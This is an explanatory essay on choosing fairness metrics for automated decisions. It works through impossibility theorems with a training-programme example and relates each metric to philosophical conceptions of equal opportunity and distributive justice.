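# Choosing a fairness metric for automated decisions by the moral principle it expresses

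## What do fairness metrics measure, and why can they not all be met?

A fairness metric is a formula that checks whether a decision system treats groups of people, such as women and men or Black and white applicants, alike in a particular respect. Banks, employers, courts and welfare agencies now use statistical predictions to help decide who gets a loan or an interview, who waits for trial in jail, and whose benefit claim an investigator reopens. The study of whether such systems are fair is called algorithmic fairness, and it draws on computer science, law and philosophy. Similar research began before the field had this name. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) reports that psychometricians have studied the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s, based on how well the tests predict later performance at school or work.

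Researchers have proposed dozens of metrics, and a system can pass one while failing another that looks just as reasonable. Much of the current literature grew out of such a case, the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use to assess defendants. Each metric also reflects a view about what people deserve and which mistakes wrong them, so choosing one is a moral decision. Mathematics, mostly involving fractions, limits that choice by determining which metrics a system can meet at the same time.

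### Four kinds of outcome

A model learns from past cases to predict a label, which is a recorded outcome such as repayment, rearrest or finishing a course. For each new person it returns a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of the positive label. The decider sets a threshold and selects everyone who scores above it. A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as race, sex or disability, on which deciders must not discriminate, whether because of discrimination law or local history.

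A "positive" prediction means that the model predicts the labeled outcome, whether that outcome is good or bad. If the label is repayment, a positive prediction brings a loan, so a false positive benefits the borrower. If the label is rearrest, a positive prediction can bring detention, so a false positive can seriously harm the defendant. This difference regularly confuses people who move from one setting to the other.

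Take a training programme with 70 places. One hundred people apply from group A and one hundred from group B. In group A, 50 of the applicants would complete the course if they got in; in group B, 20 would. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. Following its model, the programme admits 50 people from A, of whom 40 complete, and 20 people from B, of whom 16 complete. Statisticians lay out such results in a confusion matrix, a table that sets decisions against labels:

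| | A: admitted | A: turned away | B: admitted | B: turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would complete | 40 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) | 16 TP | 4 FN |
| Would not complete | 10 false positives (FP) | 40 true negatives (TN) | 4 FP | 76 TN |

In real data nobody learns whether the 130 rejected applicants would have finished, a gap that the literature calls selective labels. The example simply stipulates the answer. With all four cells in hand, every rate that matters is one cell or two divided by some larger total:

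| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | (TP + FN) / everyone | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) | 0.80 | 0.95 |

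In these 200 decisions, applicants who would finish the course have the same 80% chance of a place whether they come from A or B, and admitted applicants from both groups are equally likely to finish. Someone from B can also complain about the same decisions, because her group's selection rate is only 40% of A's (the impact ratio), and an applicant who would drop out is four times as likely to get a place if he comes from A.

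### Independence, separation and sufficiency

In *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2021) sort the common group metrics into three families, according to which statistical link between group and decision must be absent. In the formulas below, D = 1 means the decider selects the person, Y = 1 means the person has the positive label, S is the score, G is the group, and the vertical bar means "given".

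Independence holds when a person's group carries no information about the decision. The usual metric is statistical parity, also called demographic parity:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Statistical parity does not use the label, so an auditor can check it without knowing who would have succeeded. Error rates require a reliable record of outcomes, and Bargh (2026) observes in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that this is not always available. Ignoring the label also draws a standard objection. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that even a flawless model fails statistical parity when base rates differ. A flawless model would fill the 70 places with the 50 people from A and the 20 from B who will finish, giving selection rates of 50% and 20%. Filling every place under parity would mean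 selecting 35 people from each group, and since only 20 people in B would finish, at least 15 of the 35 selected from B would drop out.

Separation holds when group and decision are unrelated among people with the same label. Hardt and his co-authors gave this condition the name equalized odds. For a yes-or-no decision it comes to two equations:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

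P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The equation for Y = 1 is true positive rate parity. It is often called "equal opportunity" in the technical literature, which can be confused with the much older moral idea. The equation for Y = 0 is false positive rate parity, or predictive equality. The training programme satisfies true positive rate parity but not false positive rate parity, so it fails equalized odds.

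Sufficiency turns the conditioning round. It holds when group and label are unrelated among people who received the same decision or the same score. Predictive parity is the version for people whom the decider selected, and calibration is the version for scores:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

The programme satisfies predictive parity because 80% of admitted applicants in each group finish. It does not fully satisfy sufficiency, which also requires equal finishing rates among rejected applicants. Of those, 20% in group A would have finished, compared with 5% in group B.

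Predictive parity and calibration are different metrics, although they look interchangeable. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that a well-calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given threshold, because the scores above the threshold may be distributed differently in each group. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the admitted applicants from group A all score 0.9, and those from group B all score 0.6. If the scores are accurate, 90% of those admitted from A finish and 60% of those from B, so predictive parity fails even though a given score means the same chance of finishing in both groups.

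The families of metrics are easiest to tell apart by their denominators. Equalized odds starts from people who had the same outcome and compares how the system treated them, which Mitchell and colleagues associate with the viewpoint of the people being judged. Predictive parity compares outcomes, starting from people whom the system treated alike. This is closer to the position of the decider, who has only the prediction when deciding.

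Two further ideas concern individuals rather than group averages. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar in the respects that matter for the decision receive similar treatment, which presupposes an agreed measure of similarity. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group, according to a causal model of how group membership affects their other characteristics.

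Hardt and his co-authors call deleting the group from the programme's data "fairness through unawareness". They reject it as ineffective because other features usually predict group membership well enough for a model to reconstruct it. Deleting the column also leaves the base rates unchanged, and these cause the conflict between the metrics.

### Why the gap is forced

In the same 2017 paper, Chouldechova gave an identity that relates the error rates of any yes-or-no decision to the base rate. It follows from the counts in the confusion matrix. Let a group have N members and base rate p.

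Then pN people have the positive label, and the decider selects a share TPR of them, so TP = TPR × p × N.

Among the people selected, a share PPV are true positives and the remaining 1 − PPV are false positives. The number of false positives is therefore FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV, where TP is the number of true positives.

The false positive rate is FP divided by the number of people with the negative label, which is (1 − p)N. Substituting, N cancels:

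**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR**

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05, as in the table. The derivation does not depend on how the decisions are made, so the identity holds for a neural network, a points table or a clerk reviewing forms.

If the two groups have equal predictive values and equal true positive rates, the last two factors are the same for both, and only p/(1 − p), the odds of the positive label, differs. Those odds are 1 in group A and 1/4 in group B, so A's false positive rate must be four times B's.

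A more accurate model narrows the gap without changing that ratio. If 45 of the 50 people admitted from A finished, and 18 of the 20 from B, true positive rates and predictive values would all rise to 0.9. The false positive rates would fall to 0.10 and 0.025, halving the gap between them from 15 percentage points to 7.5. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows more generally that, for models whose scores are calibrated over the whole population, better prediction reduces the total unfairness divided among the various metrics. This is perhaps the most practical finding in the impossibility literature, because it gives people running such a system some control over the size of the conflict, even though they cannot eliminate it.

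Changing the threshold does not remove the gap in error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example in which a calibrated score is used for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and their error rates differ at every threshold. The identity does allow a few exceptions. The base rates may be equal. The predictive value may be 1, so that nobody with the negative label is selected and both false positive rates are zero. Or the true positive rate may be 0, which is consistent with the identity but makes the system useless, because it selects nobody who would have succeeded.

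Another option is to give up predictive parity and equalize the error rates. Hardt and his co-authors show how to do this after training by setting a separate threshold for each group and, where necessary, randomizing some decisions. In the training programme, raising B's false positive rate from 0.05 to A's 0.20 means admitting 12 more people from B who will drop out. B's intake is then 32, of whom 16 finish, so its predictive value falls to 0.5, compared with 0.8 for A. The programme would also need 82 places instead of 70. If it must stay at 70 and can use only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the best rule with equalized odds admits about 43 people from A and 27 from B, partly by lottery, and about 48 people finish instead of 56.

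Statistical parity collides with equalized odds for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is a weighted average of its two error-related rates:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

If two groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR), their selection rates differ by the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). So the selection rates are equal only when the base rates are equal or when TPR equals FPR, and a model with TPR equal to FPR selects people who will succeed at the same rate as people who will fail. Bargh therefore urges anyone who plans to rely on statistical parity to check the base rates first.

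Statistical parity conflicts less with predictive parity. The programme could satisfy both by admitting 20 people from each group, of whom 16 would finish. But this would leave 30 places empty, and the true positive rate would drop to 0.32 in A while staying at 0.80 in B. Full calibration is stricter than predictive parity because it requires scores to match observed frequencies within each group. Each group's average score then equals its base rate, so groups with different base rates cannot have the same average score.

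When base rates differ between groups, any two of statistical parity, equal error rates and calibration conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) credits this result to a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, then moves from particular combinations to finite checklists of criteria in general. It also proves that, when base rates differ, removing group information from the data both overall and within each outcome class removes all of the predictive signal.

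### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns yes-or-no decisions. Many systems hand a judge or a loan officer a score and leave the decision open, and for these the central result comes from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in a group who receive score s, a share s have the positive label.
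- Balance for the negative class: people with the negative label receive the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the positive label receive the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions for scores are analogous to equal error rates for decisions. The theorem is that a scoring method can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction.

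The proof needs little more than the identity did. Calibration means that a group's scores add up to the number of its members who have the positive label, since ten people who score 0.3 include three positives, and likewise all the way up the scale. Call the average score of the negatives x and that of the positives y. Per head of the group, then,

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

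The equation again includes the odds of the positive label. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the odds differ between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy the equation for both only when 1 − y is zero. Then y is 1 and x is 0, so every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

The training programme shows how large an ordinary violation is. Suitable calibrated scores would be 0.8 for everyone admitted, 0.2 for rejected applicants in A and 0.05 for rejected applicants in B. The average scores are then close for applicants who would finish (0.68 in A and 0.65 in B) but far apart for those who would not (0.32 in A and about 0.09 in B).

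Neither exception helps much in practice. Nobody can perfectly predict human behaviour in lending or criminal justice. Groups do sometimes have equal base rates, but this only makes it possible for the metrics to agree. Kleinberg and colleagues satisfy all three conditions in that case by giving everybody the same score, which is useless for deciding between them. In Ruf and Detyniecki's insurance example, one in three claims is fraudulent for both men and women, yet the fraud detector clears 79% of men's honest claims and only 57% of women's. The insurer could have had a system with equal rates for both sexes, so it cannot blame the gap on a conflict between metrics.

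The conflict remains even if the three conditions only have to hold approximately. A second theorem in the Kleinberg paper shows that a score can come close to meeting all three only in a situation close to one of the two exceptions. Where base rates differ by just a point or two, the remaining gaps may be too small to matter.

The theorems take the base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops that assumption and lets people change their behavior in response to the classifier, as applicants might prepare harder for a course they have a real chance of entering. If such responses brought the groups' base rates closer together, the conflict between the metrics would weaken. When the programme makes its decisions, however, its applicants' base rates are already fixed.

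### Someone has to choose

Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one condition over another. They conclude that, outside the two exceptions, any way of assigning risk scores is open to a reasonable charge of bias, whether an algorithm or a panel of people assigns them. Returning to human judgement therefore does not avoid the problem. Some scholars doubt that the theorems concern fairness at all. Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, think that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Even on their view, whoever runs the training programme must still decide which of its rates to equalize, if any.

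*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that practitioners have to make this trade-off explicitly, based on the setting. In practice, they often make it by default. Mitchell and colleagues report that models tend to be calibrated within groups without any special effort, because a flexible model with enough good data comes close to the true probabilities for everyone. A team that trains for accuracy and never discusses fairness will therefore usually end up with a nearly calibrated model, and where base rates differ, it will have accepted unequal error and selection rates.

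## What does each group metric assume people deserve?

To judge a complaint about group B's low selection rate, the director of the training programme has to decide what gives an applicant a claim to a place, and the confusion matrix provides no basis for that decision. Group B did badly if everyone who applies has an equal claim, but did as well as group A if only people who would finish the course have a claim.

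Political philosophers have debated such claims for about fifty years under the name of equality of opportunity. They assume that some positions are more desirable than others, and ask what would make the competition for them fair and therefore the resulting inequality acceptable. Computer scientists and philosophers have since tried to match each fairness metric to one of the views from this debate.

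### Three conceptions of equal opportunity

Formal equality of opportunity, also known as "careers open to talents", lets anyone apply for a position and requires the decision-maker to judge applicants only on relevant qualifications, not on noble birth or sex. Machine learning practitioners usually implement this by removing group membership from the data. Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, add that a test must also be equally valid for every group. Their example is the SAT, an American college admission test. It overstates the college potential of students who can pay for preparation and understates that of students who can't, so it breaches formal equality even if the examiners don't know which group each student belongs to.

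Blindness can also backfire. The American "Ban the Box" campaign sought to stop employers from asking about criminal records at the first stage of hiring, and in 2021 Khan and her co-authors praised it as a strong use of the formal view. But *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2022) reported field studies in which employers who could not see applicants' records used their group to guess whether they had one. This hurt young Black men without convictions and helped white applicants with them.

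The best-known objection to formal equality comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a society that prizes its warriors. Any child may take the test to become one, but only the children of warriors get enough food and training to pass. The contest is formally fair, but its result depends almost entirely on birth. Khan and her co-authors call this the "before" problem and pair it with an "after" problem, where whoever wins a position also gains training and experience that help them win the next one. For example, a bank that gives women smaller portfolios and promotes them more slowly can later reject them for a senior post because of their weaker records. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering".

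Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, follow the philosopher Richard Arneson in also listing a libertarian conception of equal opportunity. On this conception, people may do what they like with whatever they legitimately own, short of force, fraud and theft. The paper notes that a company would then be free to use any algorithm, even one that takes race or gender as an input. Khan and colleagues reply that this is not a form of equal opportunity, because it equalizes nothing and removes no arbitrary barrier. They seem to be right, at least for the purpose of choosing a metric, because a director who held the libertarian view would have no reason to compare the two groups.

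In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls wanted to correct unfairness that arises before people compete. Under his fair equality of opportunity, people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have equal prospects "regardless of their initial place in the social system" (quoted by Khan and colleagues). Rawls distinguished a social lottery, which determines people's families and neighbourhoods, from a natural lottery, which determines their talents. He thought that nobody deserves the result of either, but his principle of fair opportunity corrects only for the social lottery. He left the remaining inequality to the difference principle, which permits inequalities only where they most benefit the worst off.

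*Fairness and Machine Fairness*, by Castro, O'Brien and Schwan, adopts Arneson's definition of substantive equality of opportunity, which is less demanding than Rawls's. It requires open, merit-based selection and enough opportunity for everyone to develop the necessary qualifications. In the warrior society, decent food and training for every child might be enough to meet it, even if warriors' children still had better. Rawls would still object if equally gifted children had unequal chances.

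Luck egalitarians, among them the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, think that Rawls does not go far enough. They would let a person's choices affect how well they do, but not unchosen circumstances, which on a strict reading include native talent. Choice and circumstance are hard to tell apart. Khan and colleagues describe a child born into a circus family who has a gift for acrobatics and practises hard. The family notices and coaches the child, who then practises harder, so no one could say how much of the resulting skill is luck.

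The economist John Roemer avoids the difficulty by sorting people into types that share the same circumstances and measuring each person's effort by their rank within their own type. If one type puts in less effort on average than another, he attributes the difference to the types' circumstances and does not hold individuals responsible for it.

Economists have written both ideas as formulas, which Heidari and her co-authors take over. Let c be a person's circumstances and e their effort, a label that covers everything for which they are accountable, including talent in Rawls's case. Let π be the rank of that effort within the type, and let F be the distribution of benefits that a policy produces. For any two circumstances c and c′:

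Rawls: F(benefit | c, e) = F(benefit | c′, e), for every level of effort e

Roemer: F(benefit | c, π) = F(benefit | c′, π), for every rank π

Heidari and colleagues illustrate the difference with four job applicants. Years of education stand for effort, and gender is the circumstance:

| Applicant | Years of education | Rank within own gender |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 1st of the women |
| Anna | 3 | 2nd of the women |
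| Ben | 7 | 1st of the men |
| Bob | 5 | 2nd of the men |

The Rawlsian formula gives Alice and Bob the same prospects, since each has five years of education. Roemer's formula gives Alice the same prospects as Ben, because each has the most education among applicants of their gender, and gives Anna the same prospects as Bob. Bob may then get a worse job than Alice even though both studied for five years.

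The example fits the Rawlsian formula better than it fits Rawls's own view. The formula requires a kind of effort that circumstances have not shaped, and schooling is one of the first things that sexism would shape. If Alice would have studied for seven years in a fairer society, Rawls would object to the inequality in her schooling. Treating her like Bob when they both apply for a job comes close to formal equality. Roemer's approach has a different problem, which Khan and her co-authors liken to comparing apples and oranges. It ranks Alice and Ben equally, so it gives an employer with one job to fill no way to choose between them. Employers might also object that they need people who are qualified today, whatever those people would have become in better circumstances.

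### From deserts to error rates

Heidari and her co-authors translate these views into conditions on a predictive model. They first divide a person's features into those it is acceptable to hold the person accountable for, such as job experience, and those it is not, such as race, gender and perhaps postcode. They leave it to the people affected and to experts in the field to decide which features belong in each group.

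Next they give each person a deserved utility, which they call "effort-based": the benefit, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the person ought to receive on the strength of the accountable features alone. The actual utility is the benefit that the person gets once the model has made its prediction. What matters for fairness is the difference:

**advantage = actual utility − deserved utility**

Suppose an employee deserves a salary worth 0.6 for her experience. A model that assigns her a salary worth 0.7 gives her an advantage of 0.1, and one that assigns her 0.5 gives her an advantage of −0.1. A perfect predictor of what people deserve would give everybody an advantage of zero. Real models make mistakes, so some people get more than they deserve and others get less. On this account, a model is fair if people who deserve the same face the same distribution of advantages, whatever their group.

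Different choices of deserved and actual utility then turn this condition into different metrics:

| Metric | Deserved utility | Actual utility | Conception, according to Heidari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The same for everyone | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Equalized odds | The label | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Predictive value parity | The prediction | The label | Luck egalitarian |
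| Accuracy parity | The same for everyone | The squared error | Rawlsian |

Predictive value parity here means equal positive and equal negative predictive values, which is sufficiency for yes-or-no decisions.

The proof for equalized odds takes a few lines. Write D for the decision and Y for the label, each 0 or 1. The actual utility is D and the deserved utility is Y, so the advantage is D − Y. The Rawlsian condition compares people who deserve the same, which means people with the same label y. Among them the advantage is D − y, and since y is fixed, this takes its higher value exactly when D = 1. Its distribution is therefore the same in both groups if and only if

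P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

These are the two equations of equalized odds. Statistical parity instead assumes that everyone deserves the same utility, so it compares whole groups, and equal distributions of advantage mean equal selection rates.

Applied to the training programme, equalized odds implies that everyone who would finish deserves a place and nobody else does. The programme therefore denied a deserved place to 10 people in group A and 4 in group B, which was 20% of the would-be finishers in each group. It still fails the metric because its false positive rates are unequal. Any injustice would be that people in group B who would not finish were less likely than those in group A to get a place they didn't deserve. That is hard to call a wrong, and many people who favour equal false negative rates may well want to drop the requirement of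 equal false positive rates.

### What the mapping can and cannot establish

The mapping shows only that equal opportunity requires equalized odds if a place is the benefit and the label settles what people deserve. A critic can reject either condition, so the mapping does not show that any metric is right. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that labels can record the effects of past injustice. In their experiment on American crime data, a poorly matched metric badly hurt the disadvantaged group.

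Accuracy parity can be derived from equal opportunity only by supposing that people gain from being misjudged, in either direction. An employee who gets more than she merits and one who gets less would then count as equally fortunate. Heidari and her co-authors rightly present this as a flaw in the metric. It also shows that a metric can belong in the table, with a tidy derivation from equal opportunity, and still rest on a premise that no one believes.

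Predictive value parity assumes that people deserve what the model predicts for them and that the benefit is the labelled outcome. Heidari and her co-authors defend the first assumption by comparing it to drink-driving law. Who crashes is largely luck, so the law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they take, even though only a few of them crash. Their example for both assumptions is an online course that ends in an oral exam. A model tells each student whether they are likely to pass, and anyone who tries and fails must wait a year. The benefit comes from passing, not from the prediction, and students are arguably responsible for the prediction because the model bases it on how they have studied.

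Neither example is much like hiring or lending. The exam model only gives advice, while the training programme's model decides who gets in. A drunk driver is dangerous whether or not anyone estimates the danger, but a prediction is an estimate and may be wrong. If applicants deserved whatever the model predicted, the director could change what they deserve by buying a different model.

The proof for predictive value parity also has a gap. Roemer compares people who hold the same rank within their group. According to the proof, a yes-or-no model makes only two predictions, so there are only two ranks, and people with the same prediction share a rank. But they share a rank only if the model selects the same fraction of each group. The training programme admits the top half of group A and the top fifth of group B, so an applicant who ranks above 70% of her group gets a place if she is in A but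 not if she is in B.

The programme's original numbers do not satisfy predictive value parity, but a small change fixes that. Suppose the model admits 60 people from group A, of whom 48 would finish, and rejects 40, of whom 2 would have finished, while group B's numbers stay the same. Predictive value parity now holds exactly, because 80% of admitted applicants and 5% of rejected applicants would finish in both groups. But applicants between the 40th and 80th percentiles of group A are all admitted, and 80% of them would finish, while those at the same percentiles of group B are all rejected, and only 5% of them would finish. Roemer's condition fails because people of equal rank have very different prospects.

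Equal selection rates would close the gap, but at a price. A group's base rate is

selection rate × PPV + (1 − selection rate) × (1 − NPV)

so two groups with equal selection rates and equal predictive values also have equal base rates. The luck-egalitarian derivation of predictive value parity therefore works only in the case where the metrics need not conflict. Someone could rescue it by calling "admitted" the first rank and "rejected" the second, however many people hold each. That would compare people directly by their predictions and throw away the adjustment for circumstances, which was Roemer's whole idea.

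Roemer's principle leads instead to statistical parity if the place itself is the benefit and the model's scores supply the ranks. People of equal rank must then have the same chance of a place, and averaging over all ranks gives both groups the same selection rate. Khan and colleagues (2022) follow the same procedure for a college that takes everyone above the 80th percentile of their own group, a fifth of each. With 70 places, the training programme would take the top 35 from A and the top 35 from B.

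### Choosing the benefit, the claim and the pattern

*Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (Baumann and Heitz, 2022) simplifies the scheme by dropping the subtraction in Heidari's formula. Fairness compares only people with the same deserved utility, so subtracting it from everyone being compared makes no difference. The remaining choices are what the benefit is and which people have an equal claim to it.

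They work with a principle called fair equality of chances, which Loi and Heidari, two of the authors of the original mapping, helped to formulate. Let U be the benefit and let J be the feature that justifies unequal benefits, if there is one. A decision rule satisfies the principle if, for every value j,

E(U | J = j, G = A) = E(U | J = j, G = B)

where E is the average. Among people with equal claims, in other words, both groups can expect the same benefit. J does not have to measure effort or responsibility. It can be need, merit or anything else that grounds a moral claim, which suits settings such as medicine and welfare, where what a person did to end up in need may be beside the point. The principle also makes no use of ranks, so it avoids the gap in the earlier proof.

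Baumann and Heitz extend it to cover the standard metrics. Some of them compare only one value of J, because the decider regards inequality at the other value as morally irrelevant:

| Metric | Benefit U | Basis of the claim J | People compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Decision | None | Everyone |
| Conditional statistical parity | Decision | Legitimate features, such as a required certificate | Those with the same features |
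| Equalized odds | Decision | Label | Both labels, separately |
| True positive rate parity | Decision | Label | Positive label only |
| False positive rate parity | Decision | Label | Negative label only |
| Sufficiency | Label | Decision | Both decisions, separately |
| Predictive parity | Label | Decision | Selected people only |

A bank can require true positive rate parity instead of equalized odds if it holds that only people who would repay have a claim to a loan, and that nobody is wronged if some people who would default get one too. Baumann and Heitz add that someone might see a loan to a person who cannot repay it as a harm, and might want that harm spread evenly too. The bank would then also have to consider its false positives.

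A system can pass any of these tests and still serve the people with claims poorly. If the director drew 70 names at random from the 200 applicants, each applicant would have a 35% chance of a place. In expectation, this lottery would satisfy statistical parity, equalized odds and both one-sided versions, yet 65% of the applicants who would have finished would not get a place. Fair equality of chances governs how a benefit is divided between groups, so the director needs another reason to prefer applicants who will use the places.

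Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, widen the scheme again. An evaluator makes four choices: how to measure utility, which groups to compare, what differentiates people's claims, and which pattern counts as a just distribution. For utility they assign a value to each cell of the confusion matrix. Call these values w(TP), w(FP), w(FN) and w(TN), one for a person in each position. Among selected people in a group, the average utility is then

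w(TP) × PPV + w(FP) × (1 − PPV)

If w(TP) and w(FP) differ from each other but are the same for both groups, the averages match if and only if the predictive values match. Predictive parity therefore follows from many utilities, including one in which a loan helps those who repay and ruins those who default. True positive rate parity follows in the same way when w(TP) and w(FN) differ. Statistical parity is harder to derive, because selection has to be worth the same to everybody, whatever their label.

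The scheme is most useful for exposing assumptions. According to Baumann and colleagues, a lender that chooses true positive rate parity between men and women assumes that a loan is worth the same to every borrower who would repay it, that nobody else has a claim, and that approving the same share of male and female repayers is fair even if both sexes end up worse off. They think each assumption is open to dispute.

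All the standard metrics call for equality, but philosophers have defended other patterns of distribution. Maximin requires the decision rule under which the worst-off group does best. Prioritarianism maximizes total utility, with extra weight on the worst-off group's utility. Sufficientarianism sets a minimum for every group and allows any inequality above it.

These patterns can disagree about the training programme. Suppose that finishing the course is worth 1 to an applicant, dropping out costs 0.5 in wasted months, and rejection is worth 0. Suppose too that all applicants have an equal claim to utility, and that the director can use only the model's yes-or-no predictions, with a lottery among applicants who have the same prediction. Three admission rules then give these averages per applicant:

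| Places for A and B | Average utility, A | Average utility, B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 20 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 35 and 35 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 20 and 20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Only the rule with 20 places each gives equality, and it does so by taking 30 places from A without helping B, which philosophers call levelling down. Under maximin, that rule and the present one are equally good, because the worse-off group's average is 0.14 under both. A prioritarian who counts the worse-off group double prefers the present rule. A sufficientarian with a minimum of 0.1 accepts either. Giving 35 places each is not the best choice under any of these patterns, because nearly all the extra people admitted from B would drop out and end up worse off.

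The ranking depends on the utilities, though. If a place is worth 1 to everyone who gets it, even if they drop out after a few weeks, then B's average under the three rules is 0.20, 0.35 and 0.20, and maximin favours giving each group 35 places. A director who wants to help group B needs to find out how dropping out affects people before choosing a metric.

### Rewarding qualifications or building them

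All of these schemes compare the people being considered for a single decision. Khan and colleagues think this misses most of what Rawls and the luck egalitarians cared about, which was whether people had the chance to develop their abilities. By the time an algorithm scores an applicant, that chance has passed. But the decision can still affect the next contest, because a job or a university place is itself a chance to become qualified.

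They therefore arrange decisions along a spectrum. At the formal end, the decider rewards the qualifications that people already have. At the substantive end, every selection serves to hand out opportunities to build them. Khan and her co-authors place six cases between the two:

- A king holds a footrace to see whether anyone can outrun him. Formal equality is enough, because nobody is trying to train athletes.
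- A bank lends on the basis of present creditworthiness. This is also mainly formal, with blindness to irrelevant traits and a score that is equally valid for all groups.
- A talent show holds blind auditions, but its judges also favour singers who would benefit from the coaching.
- A company hires anyone who can code, with or without a degree, and trains them.
- A university admits students for their potential, for instance by taking the best from each type of background.
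- A group finds itself shut out of almost every desirable position, like Sisyphus with his boulder. Here a purely substantive approach may be necessary.

They consider neither extreme desirable as a general policy. As a compromise, they describe a law firm that requires a paralegal certificate and then draws lots among the certified applicants for interviews. The firm gets people who can do the work without having to guess which part of their records they deserve credit for.

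The spectrum recommends ways of selecting people but doesn't specify a metric. The law firm's procedure implies conditional statistical parity, with the certificate as the legitimate feature, because all certified applicants have the same chance of an interview whatever their group. The training programme seems to belong near the substantive end, since its purpose is to build qualifications. Its director could set a minimum standard for coping with the course and hold a lottery among the applicants who meet it. How much this would help group B depends on how high the minimum is. If few people in B reach it, the lottery will leave the gap in selection rates largely unchanged.

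Khan et al. agree with Heidari et al. that equal opportunity is the right principle, but they object to "the reduction of moral reasoning to mathematical proofs", because proofs obscure the moral views that practitioners need to be able to state and defend. The gap in the derivation of predictive value parity is a good example. A practitioner who trusted the table could adopt that metric believing that it implements Roemer's programme, when Roemer's own method would have led to statistical parity. But the gap could be found because Heidari et al. had written the argument out as a proof. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to replace a moral argument with a derivation, but a weaker reason not to check the argument with one.

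Khan and her co-authors assigned metrics to doctrines differently in 2022. They class calibration and predictive parity as formal equality of opportunity, whereas Heidari and her co-authors class predictive value parity as luck egalitarian. Equalized odds is Rawlsian in Heidari's table but "formal-plus" in Khan's paper. That term comes from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who wanted to award bonus points to groups whose future performance a test underestimates.

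These classifications have problems too. In the training programme, predictive parity concerns how many of the applicants above the threshold go on to finish. Khan and colleagues read it as giving all highly qualified people the same chance of a positive outcome, but every applicant above the threshold gets a place whether or not predictive parity holds. Unequal error rates also don't always mean that a test underestimates someone, since calibrated scores produce them too when base rates differ. If a test does underestimate group B, people from B will do better than others with the same score, and a calibration check will reveal it. Fishkin's bonus points therefore seem closer to calibration than to equalized odds.

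Two careful teams have thus linked the same formulas to different philosophers. A director will probably do better to ignore the philosophers and argue directly about the benefit and the claim, since these determine the metric.

### Conflicting metrics as conflicting values

Heidari and colleagues read the impossibility theorems as clashes between moral assumptions. Equalized odds assumes that people with the same label are equally deserving, while predictive value parity assumes this of people with the same prediction. They argue that usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given setting, so there is seldom a moral reason to want both metrics. Khan and colleagues find the incompatibility unsurprising, because formal and substantive equality conflict and philosophers expect trade-offs between values. In their later paper, they describe it as a conflict between two kinds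 of fair contest among people whose chances in life have been unequal, one that rewards past performance and one that estimates future performance.

This gives the director a principled reason to choose one metric and accept failing another, but the choice can still leave a fair claim unmet. Heidari's argument assumes that each decision distributes one benefit on one ground, and some decisions distribute more. Would-be finishers have a claim to a place, and the people admitted may also have a claim to a course that serves them equally well whichever group they come from. A director who accepts both claims wants equal true positive rates and equal predictive values. The programme delivers both, but its false positive rates are unequal. If the director also decides that dropouts from B deserve the same chance of admission as dropouts from A, at least one of the three equalities will have to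 be given up, because they are arithmetically incompatible here.

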